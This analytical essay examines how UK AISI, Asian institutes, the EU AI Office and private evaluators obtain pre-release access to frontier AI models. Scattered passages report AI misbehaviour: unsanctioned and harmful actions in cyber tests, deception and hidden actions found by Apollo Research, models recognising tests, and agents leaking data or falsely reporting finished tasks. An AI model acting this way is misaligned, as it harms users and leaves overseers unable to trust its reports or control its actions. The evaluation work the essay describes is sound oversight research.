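In the summer of 2026 Anthropic had to deal with the finding that its Mythos 5 model was involved in 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI discovered in its own cyber tests (Ticong, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged that the model's behaviour had contributed, along with failures in security controls. It tightened containment and monitoring as part of a wider review that also covered other incidents. It also paused some external cyber evaluations, which may have been prudent but reduced what outsiders could test.

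Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1, the next version, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI's findings may have contributed little to the drop, since its incident report came only weeks before the new model's launch. Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. This happened in September, the month the White House asked labs to withhold new models from AISI, so Anthropic may have been responding to that request rather than penalising AISI for bad news.

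## Did access come before or after expertise?

The labs promised the UK government access to their models when it employed almost nobody who could test them. They took eight months to start providing that access, and by then the government had hired a small team. Expertise therefore can't explain the original promise, though it may explain why the labs later kept it and went further.

### A promise to a department with one researcher

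On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes a polite conversation about economic opportunities until Sunak surprised the visitors by turning to the risks. All three agreed to let the government's new taskforce test their latest models before release, an agreement no other country had.

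In that day's joint statement, the three agreed only to "work closely" with the taskforce, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The promise of access became public on 12 June, when Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, announced that the labs would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The wording was loose enough that a lab could claim to honour it by giving the taskforce priority access to a model already on sale. TIME reports that a small Downing Street team was then still trying to work out what the labs had agreed to.

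At the time, the science department had one frontier AI researcher, and the Frontier AI Taskforce had no test results to show. Some people in the industry doubted that governments could ever become competent. The taskforce quoted Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who had said in May of that year that there was "no one in the government who could get it right".

The labs may have agreed because they expected the government to acquire expertise. Ministers had announced £100 million for the taskforce in April, and the joint statement mentions the money in the same sentence as the chief executives' agreement to cooperate. So the budget came before the promise, although the experts did not, and it probably made the request easier to take seriously. But a simpler explanation is that a prime minister asked the chief executives in person. The agreement was so vague that it committed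 them to little, and refusing in front of two rivals would have been awkward.

The promise was also a smaller step than it seems, because at least two of the three labs had already worked with outside testers before the British government asked. ARC Evals, which later became METR, had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and by September it was a partner of the taskforce.

### Negotiating the terms

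According to TIME, the government first asked the labs for their model weights, which would have let its researchers study the models' inner workings. The labs refused, because handing their most valuable property to one government would make it harder to refuse others. Officials then found that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that they should never have made it. A more experienced team would probably have known beforehand that a chat interface was enough. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, later told TIME that the institute would ask again, "more intensely", if its research came to need the weights.

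The two sides also had to settle whether a lab could watch the tests on its own computers. Some researchers feared that a company could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour if it saw the questions. The labs agreed not to keep logs of the government's tests or make individual testers identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type classified information into the models. Irving said the testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, since a model that can plan advanced experiments on one can do so on the other.

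By 30 October the government had a proper research team, but the Frontier AI Taskforce wrote in its second progress report that it was still working with the companies to secure the access they had promised.

### The agreement at Bletchley

Sunak announced a broader agreement at the Bletchley Park summit on 2 November 2023. In a UK government press release he called it "historic" and described governments and companies working together to test models before and after release. The summit chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is weaker. In it, governments and companies recognise the importance of collaborating on tests and express a "shared ambition" to do so, but no company undertakes to give AISI a model and there is no deadline. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament said the companies had agreed to "support" independent evaluation of their next models, but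 did not specify who would carry it out.

The Bletchley text also gives governments a role in testing frontier models "developed within their countries", in collaboration with other governments where appropriate. Read literally, this makes OpenAI and Anthropic mainly an American responsibility and leaves Britain with a strong claim only on Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent. Another clause preserves any government's right to protect its citizens from models used in its country. Still, AISI depended from the start on companies in another state's jurisdiction. This had practical consequences in September 2026, when the White House asked labs to withhold models.

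The June promise of access did not pass automatically from the taskforce to AISI. In the founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote only that it would "seek" the same access for the new institute.

The labs' leaders warmly praised AISI's potential. In *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report as chair, Hogarth (2024) quotes Altman as calling AISI "poised to make important contributions". People describe promising newcomers this way, so the quote is weak evidence that the labs respected AISI for work it had already done.

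### One model by the spring of 2024

In a report published on 5 February 2024, Hogarth announced that AISI had 23 technical researchers and had begun pre-deployment testing. One of the first models it tested was Google's Gemini Ultra. TIME's sources said AISI tested it before its public launch and found no significant risks beyond those already known.

Other companies were hesitant. *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a summary of a Financial Times report from the same week, describes Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta pressing AISI to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. The first question is about competence, since a company with a launch date doesn't want to wait for testers who have no timetable. This is some of the most direct evidence that capacity affected delivery, though it is second-hand. The second question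 is about power, namely whether an unwelcome result could delay a product.

The AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (May 2024) describes "real engagement" from the leading companies. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by then, but the report mentions a test of only one frontier model before deployment. The chancellor had announced that test in the spring Budget, and the model was probably Gemini Ultra. By Hogarth's count, nine companies had agreed at Bletchley to work with governments on such tests.

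Politico reported that AISI could not get access to some developers' unreleased models. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) called this "a major concern" if accurate. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that the committee wanted ministers to name any developer that had refused access. The department did not respond when the magazine asked whether AISI had tested all the models the companies had promised. AISI's count suggests that Politico was right and most of the companies had not yet handed over an unreleased model.

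In its first year, the government's team grew from one researcher to more than 30 and had one pre-release test to announce. Hiring skilled people was not enough to make the labs keep their word quickly. But a new team needs time to build its tests, so the credibility explanation would also predict a delay of a few months.

### Anthropic and OpenAI follow

Anthropic gave AISI a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing the model in June 2024, and AISI shared its results with its American counterpart. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this access was probably "maximally shallow". Anthropic had described as internal its techniques for getting answers the model would normally refuse to give. The inference also relies on Anthropic's silence, but it is reasonable because Anthropic would presumably have mentioned any further access.

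The British and American institutes then tested two models in parallel. The first was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) notes that the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests". The institutes found the model better than any other they had tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research, and they could routinely bypass its safeguards. In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their tests of the second model, OpenAI's o1.

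The American institute's role makes AISI's success in gaining access harder to interpret. The American institute had about a tenth of AISI's budget, yet in August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for early access to their models. AISI's first known pre-release test of an OpenAI model came after those agreements. Donelan's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* also describes an April agreement between the two countries to share access to models. OpenAI may therefore have been accommodating the US government as much as the British one. Anthropic's decision in June is better evidence of AISI's own standing, because the company had not yet signed with the American institute.

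In November 2024, AISI's leaders Ilott and Leung wrote in *Our First Year* that AISI had built world-leading expertise and tools, and "that's why" OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies working with it. This can't explain the promise, which the three labs made before AISI existed, but it is a more plausible explanation for the tests. Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, reports that officials also expected legislation to make it easier to work with more companies, which suggests that they didn't think expertise would be enough to persuade the rest.

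### The record to August 2026

The table lists capacity alongside promises and known access, but it is incomplete because AISI often keeps its tests private. TIME was the first to report that AISI had completed a pre-release test of Gemini Ultra, and its report came almost a year after the test. Some of the apparent growth in access may therefore reflect the labs and AISI choosing to publish more.

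| Date | Capacity | Promise or agreement | Known access before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2023 | One frontier AI researcher, £100 million in start-up money | Three labs promise "early or priority access" | None |
| October–November 2023 | 150 years of combined experience | Bletchley statement on testing | None |
| February–May 2024 | 23 technical researchers, then more than 30 | Britain and the US agree to share model access | One model announced, probably Gemini Ultra |
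| June 2024 | More than 30 technical researchers | No new agreement known | Near-final Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| October–December 2024 | 16 models tested by November, most of them apparently already public | US institute has signed with OpenAI and Anthropic | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, in parallel with the US |
| May–August 2025 | Two years of testing experience | Anthropic has signed a wider partnership with the government | OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, with some protections off; safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 |
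| December 2025 | More than 30 models tested | Google DeepMind promises "priority technical access" for 36 months | No newly announced test |
| April 2026 | More than 100 technical staff | No new agreement known | Claude Mythos Preview; GPT-5.5 and its safeguards |
| July–August 2026 | More than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | No new agreement known | GPT-5.6, over several rounds |

AISI's access has grown more in depth than in the number of models it covers. In June 2024 Anthropic apparently gave AISI little more than an early look at a chatbot. A year later OpenAI and Anthropic were removing protections for AISI's tests and showing it how their safeguards responded to attacks. By April 2026 AISI was testing Mythos, a model Anthropic was keeping from the public.

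Over the same period AISI hired most of its technical staff, released dozens of ready-made tests and built its simulated networks. Deeper access followed this growth in capacity, as would be expected if labs were responding to AISI's work. But the promise of access also helped AISI recruit the experts who then made that access worth giving. Before it had received any unreleased models, the taskforce was telling potential recruits that the labs had promised "deep model access".

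### What else changed?

AISI's work came after the 2023 promise, so it can't have been the reason for that promise. The work did come before the deeper access of 2025, but so did several other possible causes, so the dates can't show that the work led to that access. It is more useful to look for times when one of these possible causes had weakened or not yet begun.

Sunak's attention is the easiest influence to separate from the others. It is probably the main reason the labs made their promise. But both sets of parallel tests with the Americans and all the deeper access came after he lost office in July 2024, so the labs clearly had reasons to cooperate beyond pleasing him. They may still have cared about good relations with Downing Street, where AISI's chief technology officer advised Sunak's successor.

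The new government's commercial ties to Anthropic also came too late to explain the first tests. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, describes the February 2025 agreement as a major deal. By then, Anthropic had let AISI test two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The deal could have encouraged the closer cooperation that followed, or the earlier testing could have made the deal easier to reach.

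The threat of legislation rose and fell:

- In March 2023 ministers planned to leave AI to existing regulators, according to Reuters' *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023). By June, the New Statesman noted, they were briefing journalists that they would take a harder line.
- After Bletchley, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told MPs that there would be no AI bill that session, as a UK Parliament transcript records.
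- Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the most powerful developers. A minister repeated the promise on 3 February 2025, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025).
- Later that year Computing's *IT Essentials* relayed a Labour source's description of the bill as "properly in the background".

Fear of British legislation explains the events of 2024 quite well. Anthropic gave AISI access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet during an election campaign that Labour was expected to win, and the tests with the Americans took place while the new government was promising a law. But OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI deeper access in 2025, as the bill was becoming less likely. If fear of legislation had been their main motive, they should have offered less access. This evidence weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a company might still cooperate to keep a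 shelved bill from being revived.

Google DeepMind's base in London may help explain why a Google model was the first that AISI is known to have tested before release. The company had more at stake in Britain than its rivals and more staff within reach of ministers. Sunak praised its decision to put its headquarters there in the speech where he announced the labs' promise. OpenAI and Anthropic had some stake too, having recently set up European headquarters in Britain, according to The Decoder's *UK government gains access to OpenAI and DeepMind's AI models*. But DeepMind was in London throughout, so its location can't by itself explain why access was shallow in 2024 and much deeper a year later. It also can't alone explain why Anthropic gave AISI Mythos.

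The models' growing skill at cyberattacks and other dangerous tasks is harder to rule out as a cause of deeper access. A lab with a more dangerous model has more reason to want outside help, whoever provides it. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calling third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem" and adds that government institutes have national security information that labs lack. Labs could therefore have given AISI deeper access because their models had become more dangerous, even if its staff had stopped improving in 2024.

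The Star reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for testing. Several other countries had safety institutes by April 2026, and Mythos was as dangerous to their networks as to Britain's. AISI's larger staff and longer record are obvious possible reasons for Anthropic's choice, but so are Britain's intelligence ties with Washington.

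## What access do smaller institutes and private evaluators get?

South Korea and Japan each have a government AI safety institute and have signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. There is no public record of either institute testing a frontier lab's model before release. Two private evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, have repeatedly done such testing without state backing. AISI has money, skilled staff and political backing all at once, so these cases help show which matters most.

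### South Korea: 42 tests, none before release

South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 as part of a public research body, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. It began with eight staff on secondment and planned to grow to about 30, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*.

The Korean institute's testing team has grown slowly. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, reports government figures obtained by Lee Jeong-heon, a member of the Korean parliament. The institute's evaluation office has seven people, but only six test models, because the other works on law and standards. AISI's figure of more than 100 technical staff includes researchers who may rarely test a model, so the two numbers are not quite comparable, but the gap is still very large.

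The institute uses five servers for AI work and rents two of them from a commercial cloud. If each server holds eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory per chip, the other three have 1,920 gigabytes in total, too little to load Kimi K3, the large Chinese open-weight model that needs about 2,800. Newer chips have more memory, but Lee's office also thought the equipment inadequate for models with trillions of parameters. The lack of memory mainly limits the institute's research on open models.

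Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reports that South Korea's institute had evaluated 42 models by August 2026, none of them before release. The country had no legal or institutional channel for receiving a model early. The science ministry defended the institute by saying that few governments publish tests of commercial models, and that Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France and Australia had published none. It credited Britain with only two, both joint projects with the United States. That figure is clearly too low, so the ministry's count for the other countries may also be unreliable. A government can also test a model and keep the results private, as AISI often does.

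The Korean institute kept most of its results private too. Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*, reports that the list of 42 models gave their names and what the institute had tested, but no detailed results. The institute now intends to publish as much as it can unless the company objects, and may hide a model's name at the company's request. Those terms might appeal to a lab considering offering early access, but they give the lab a good deal of control over what the public learns.

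South Korea has also made agreements with three frontier labs. The science ministry signed one with Google DeepMind in April 2026 and one with Anthropic in June, and the institute signed one with OpenAI the same month. OpenAI and the institute will share testing methods and develop an evaluation system suited to the Korean language and society, Digital Today reported. The Anthropic agreement includes red-teaming of AI agents, according to Digital Today's *Science ministry Anthropic sign MOU on global AI safety and security*. Anthropic had opened its Seoul office the day before the announcement, so it had commercial reasons to be on good terms with the ministry.

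After the labs made their promise to Sunak in 2023, AISI had to wait eight months for a model, and the Korean agreements may also lead to access later. But in November Kim Myung-joo, the institute's head, still listed early access among its unsolved problems. Kim Myung-joo told Kim Dong-won (2026), in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, that companies don't invite an institute in just because it wants to test their models, and that South Korea would need diplomacy and rules as well as better skills. The head of an institute without such rules has an obvious reason to ask for them, but the institute had by then tested dozens of models without receiving one early, so experience alone had not been enough.

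### Japan: the money arrived before the testers

Japan's institute is a better test of the effect of funding. It received ¥380 million (£1.9 million) from the fiscal year 2024 supplementary budget and ¥8.8 billion (£44 million), about 23 times as much, from the 2025 one. The larger sum is two-thirds of the UK AISI's annual budget.

Japan's Cabinet Office acknowledged in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (April 2026) that Japan's AI Safety Institute did not have the resources to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations. The institute relied on work by national research bodies and had recently begun to hire contractors. For example, the National Institute of Informatics made a dataset for improving the safety of Japanese-language models, which the institute shared with other countries under its own name. NEC built an automatic testing tool that the institute then released. The institute's own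 output consisted of guides for companies, such as one on red-teaming.

The Cabinet Office blamed this on a lack of staff and money. The institute had 31 people, including some shared with other organisations. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered an expansion towards 200, explicitly to match Britain. The ruling party wanted to let the institute pay specialists more than ordinary civil servants. The government's AI plan called for the institute to double its staff "immediately", according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. The Korean figures from September 2026 still show 31 people, though they may repeat the April number.

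Some of the planned recruits will not be testers. The Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend the institute 13 officials for one or two years. Five would work on guidelines, data quality and certification, three on administration, three on AI security, and two on international relations and a survey of how people use AI. The institute was separately hiring researchers and engineers, whom it needs more urgently to test frontier models.

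The ¥8.8 billion also has to pay for projects including research on the safety of robots that work alongside people, tools for checking Japanese-language output and preparations for testing frontier models. The government planned to build a testing environment within about a year and be running evaluations within three. Most of the money had probably not been spent by April, so it is too early to say that it has failed to buy access. But the Japanese case shows that a budget close to AISI's doesn't quickly produce a team that can use a lab's model.

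Anthropic signed an agreement with Japan's institute in October 2025, before the large increase in the institute's budget. They agreed to share information about evaluations, develop tools and benchmarks, and exchange views on where AI was heading. Takaichi met Anthropic's chief executive the same day and said she hoped for more investment in Japan. The Korea Times (2026) lists Japan, Britain and the United States as having made agreements with OpenAI before South Korea did, so the institute has one with OpenAI too. A government can apparently get an agreement with a lab long before it can test anything.

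| | South Korea | Japan | AISI, for comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget | 8.9bn won in 2026 (£4.8m) | ¥8.8bn from the 2025 supplementary budget (£44m) | £66m a year |
| Staff | 6 technical evaluators | 31 in total, some shared with other bodies | About 200, more than 100 of them technical |
| Compute | 5 servers | Test environment still to be built in April 2026 | Priority access to national supercomputers |
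| Main output | Tests of released models, mostly unpublished | Guides for companies | Pre-deployment tests, research and software |
| Agreements with frontier labs | OpenAI; the science ministry has others with Google DeepMind and Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic | Several, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Known tests of their models before release | None | None | Many since 2024 |

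Japan and South Korea don't seem to be waiting for labs to offer access. Japan's ruling party wants the world's leading developers to ask the country's institute to test their models before launch. In South Korea, Lee wants to change the law to give the institute control over its own hiring and budget. The South Korean government plans to spend 27.4 billion won on AI safety and trust in 2027, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). That is about three times the institute's 2026 budget, but it has to cover the whole field and is less than 0.5% of planned government spending on AI performance and infrastructure.

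### Canada, Singapore and the joint tests

Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or roughly £5 million a year, about the same as South Korea's budget. Singapore gave the job to an existing university centre that had received S$50 million in 2022, so the sum is a poor guide to how much it spends on testing models. Japan's Cabinet Office groups both countries with South Korea as places that work mainly through open-source tools and outside researchers. Canada, for example, joined AISI in the Alignment Project, a research fund worth about £15 million when they announced it in July 2025.

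These institutes pool some of their work through a ten-member international network that includes the EU, France, Kenya and Australia. The United States started it, but Britain now coordinates it, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). Yoo (2025) reported in *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* that cooperation within the network had stayed strong despite changes in American policy.

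In one of the network's joint tests, led by Singapore, nine members checked whether the safeguards of two open-weight models work equally well in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get past the safeguards. Another AI model marked the answers and people reviewed them. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI marker's reliability also varied, so a tester who relied on an automatic marker might mistake a marking error for a flaw in the model.

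This exercise needed translators and people who knew each language, which a network can supply more easily than a single institute. Anyone could download the models, so the testers didn't need any standing with a lab. Britain and the United States jointly tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, but the network's other members took no part.

South Korea and Singapore have since gone further, testing in the first half of 2026 whether AI agents would leak sensitive data while following ordinary instructions. Lee Na-yeon reports that agents sometimes looked up, passed on or disclosed information that they should have protected. Agents that did their tasks well did not always protect data. Some agents also said they had finished a task when they had not used the tools it required. The two institutes called the models A, B and C instead of naming them, so customers could not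 use the results to choose between products.

The findings are useful and suggest that a small institute can do competent work if it picks a narrow subject. They might persuade a lab to share an unreleased agent in future.

### METR and Apollo Research

METR mostly measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Under its earlier name, ARC Evals, it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 ahead of the model's release in March 2023, before the British taskforce existed. In October 2024 it announced about $17 million (£12.6 million) in philanthropic funding, more than two and a half times the Korean institute's budget for 2026, though the money was meant to last longer than a year. It had a few dozen staff in 2025. METR does not take payment from labs for its evaluations, but it has accepted free use of their models.

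In April 2025 METR had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their launch. For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI gave it four weeks, along with the model's reasoning traces and some background information about its development. This was quite deep access for an organisation with no legal powers and no government behind it. But as a condition of this access, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR disclosed this and said that none of the other reports on its website had required such approval.

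Apollo Research, based in London, looks for signs that a model is deceiving its users or secretly pursuing its own aims. It had about twenty staff in 2025 and began with philanthropic grants. Cavanaugh and Camilleri include it among the organisations that have grown up around AISI, though Apollo is a few months older than AISI.

Apollo's best-known test was of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Apollo found so much deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in the system card in May 2025 and released a later version, in which it said it had largely fixed the problem. This is a stronger public warning than any AISI is known to have given about a particular model. Publishing the advice hurt Anthropic less than it might seem, because a lab expects to keep changing an early version, but many companies would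 still have preferred to leave it out.

OpenAI also worked with Apollo on training o3 and o4-mini not to deceive. In their tests, the rate at which o3 took hidden actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers were cautious about this result because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

That problem and a lack of time kept Apollo from reaching a verdict the next time it tested a Claude model. Anthropic gave it an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the launch. Apollo saw no serious misbehaviour in its first tests, but the model often said it was probably being tested. Apollo thought it would need substantial new experiments to learn much more, and gave no formal verdict. It had the expertise to recognise the limits of its tests but could not make Anthropic delay the release, which went ahead without a verdict.

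Specialists without state backing can therefore get early access, and sometimes more than that. OpenAI also let four private companies attack GPT-5.6's safeguards alongside AISI. This fits the idea that labs respond to skill, but personal ties may have helped as well. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, had worked at OpenAI, though Marius Hobbhahn, one of Apollo's founders, came from academic research.

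A lab might also find a private evaluator easier to work with for practical reasons. An evaluator that depends on labs for access is unlikely to start regulating them, and a company that gives it a model is not obliged to do the same for nine other governments. But a private evaluator cannot ask an intelligence agency which biological recipes would work. METR and Apollo mostly test for autonomy and deception, so their access is little evidence of whether a lab would trust them with tests that draw on state secrets.

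### Is there a minimum size?

Staff numbers don't predict access well. According to the Korean figures, the American institute, CAISI, has 34 staff and a budget of about 23 billion won (£12.6 million). It has almost the same number of staff as Japan's institute, but less than a third of the money Japan received from one supplementary budget. Yet five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, take part in CAISI's pre-release tests. Apollo also got access, with fewer staff than either institute.

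Some of the difference must come from what the staff can do. CAISI tests models itself, which the Japanese institute could not do in April 2026. But CAISI is also part of the labs' home government, an advantage the Japanese institute could not gain by hiring.

The four-week test campaign costed earlier needed twelve testers, plus the engineers who built the test environment. South Korea's six evaluators would need about eight weeks for the testing alone. The White House has discussed giving American testers up to 30 days with the most dangerous models, so a lab would be unlikely to give South Korea much longer. Six people could still run a smaller test, particularly if they used Inspect and tasks that others had already built.

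How small an evaluator can be therefore depends on what it tests. Apollo can be small because it concentrates on deception. A country that wants its own tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control needs several teams with different skills. Kim Myung-joo made a similar point about chemical weapons and young people's addiction to chatbots, and wants private companies to do some of the specialist work.

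Political closeness is harder to separate from capacity. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice-chair, thinks Britain is well placed to lead on international safety standards because it has an expert institute and because Washington would probably accept British standards more readily than European ones (BBC interview, cited in Kim Dong-won, 2026, *AI 안전 평가 선도하는 영국…한국도 국제무대 나설 수 있을까*). Either reason could explain why Microsoft signed testing agreements with AISI and CAISI in May 2026.

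Being an American ally is not enough to get access. Japan and South Korea are close military allies of the United States, and both have agreements with its institute. Britain has closer intelligence ties with Washington, but Canada and Australia belong to the same intelligence alliance, the Five Eyes, and Anthropic did not give their institutes Mythos to test in April 2026. Britain, which has by far the largest testing team among these allies, did get the model. This is some of the better evidence that capacity matters, although Britain also differs from Canada and Australia in other ways, such as having Google DeepMind's headquarters and having asked the labs for access first.

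This evidence comes from a handful of cases. Only two of the smaller institutes have published enough about their resources to compare, and both are in Asian countries where language is an additional barrier. I would read these cases differently if a country such as Canada tripled its testing team and still received no access, or if a lab gave Japan an unreleased model even though Japan's institute still could not run a test.

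### Sharing instead of building

A country might do better to use AISI's work than to build its own institute. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham announced that he was "opening up the capabilities and expertise" of AISI to other countries. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office also promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards for them to discuss. The announcement included no country names, no funding and no information about whether the labs had agreed to anything.

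Software and training are the easiest things to share. AISI already gives Inspect away, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain often helped other countries set up their institutes. With ready-made tests and some training, South Korea's six evaluators could spend their time running tests instead of writing the code for them.

Results are also easy to share, because most countries are worried about the same few models. Once AISI has measured how well a model can attack a company network, telling ten governments takes little more work than telling one. But a detailed report may include instructions for getting past a safeguard, and each new reader makes a leak more likely. A lab that had let AISI see its reasoning traces might also object to AISI passing on what it learned.

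Sharing the models themselves would be much harder. AISI cannot lend Canada a model that stays on a lab's computers, so other governments would need either the lab's permission or a place on a British testing team. They would also depend on Britain's access, which lapsed in September 2026 at the White House's request.

Labs might welcome a single shared tester, since it would save them from repeating similar tests in every country. Kim Myung-joo wants foreign governments to recognise South Korean results for the same reason. *AI 안전도 '그들만의 리그'…기술 가진 자가 규칙 만든다* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint body to decide how to test frontier models and respond to accidents. Governments that cannot test models themselves would struggle to challenge the standards this body proposed.

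A country that relied entirely on AISI would also miss problems specific to its own language. Kim Myung-joo points out that a model can get different safety results in English and Korean, and the network's test in ten languages supports this. South Korea could therefore offer Korean-language tests in exchange for Britain's work on cyberattacks and weapons. In August 2026 its institute told Britain it was willing to take an active part in joint international evaluations. The institute has also suggested that South Korea might test American and Chinese models if neither country would let the other test theirs, but both would first have to trust its testers.

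## Do the European Union's legal powers gain more access?

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can legally demand deeper access to frontier models than AISI is known to have received. Yet there is no public record of it testing a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The office has held its full powers only since 2 August 2026, so it is too early to judge it fairly. But by then AISI had been testing unreleased models for two and a half years without legal powers, which shows that a government body can get access without them.

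### What the Commission can demand

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as from biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. These duties began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission would rely on warnings from outside experts in the meantime.

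Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the Commission can use in turn:

1. **Request information.** The office can require technical documents, summaries of training data and reports on a model. If a company ignores the first request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not replying.
2. **Evaluate the model.** If the documents are not enough, or the Commission's expert panel warns of a serious risk, the office can test the model itself or appoint outsiders to do it.
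3. **Require changes.** The Commission can order a company to meet its duties or reduce a risk. In the most extreme case it can restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. A company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 of the Act applies the 3% maximum to those offences too.

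Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a fine of 3% of its annual revenue would be about $2 billion, which the company spends on compute in 19 days. Losing the European market would probably hurt it more. In urgent situations, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case, if it has initial evidence that the company broke the law and sees a risk of serious damage.

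The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the detailed rules on access. The Commission can ask for access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that run it. It can ask to inspect and alter the system's state during a test, and for at least as much access as the company's own employees have. It can also set a minimum connection speed and make the company switch off any logs that would reveal the testers' questions.

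AISI had to bargain for some of this access. In 2023 the labs agreed not to log the government's tests but refused to hand over their weights. The Commission might not get weights easily either, because the access it requests must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. A lab could argue in court that the Commission can complete its evaluation without them.

The Commission's powers are weakest before a model goes on sale. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, although lawyers disagree about how much the exemption covers. AISI's most valuable access is to models at this stage. A lab could also avoid the Act by not offering a model in the EU, though it would lose the revenue.

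### A small team with outside help

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) gives a slightly higher figure for the safety team, over 40, from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Virkkunen said most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, at least two and a half times as many as the AI Office has in its safety team.

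The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office in the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety team, the team would still be smaller than AISI's technical staff. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The office's spending on testing does not seem to be public, so staff numbers are a better basis for comparison than budgets. Its employees are on the EU's common pay grades, which makes it hard to raise an offer for a particularly good engineer. AISI, by contrast, can add a large allowance to a researcher's base salary.

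The Commission can partly make up for this by using outside evaluators. It can appoint them through an open call, buy their services through a public tender or choose them directly from its Scientific Panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, mostly academics, who serve two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. One member is Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research.

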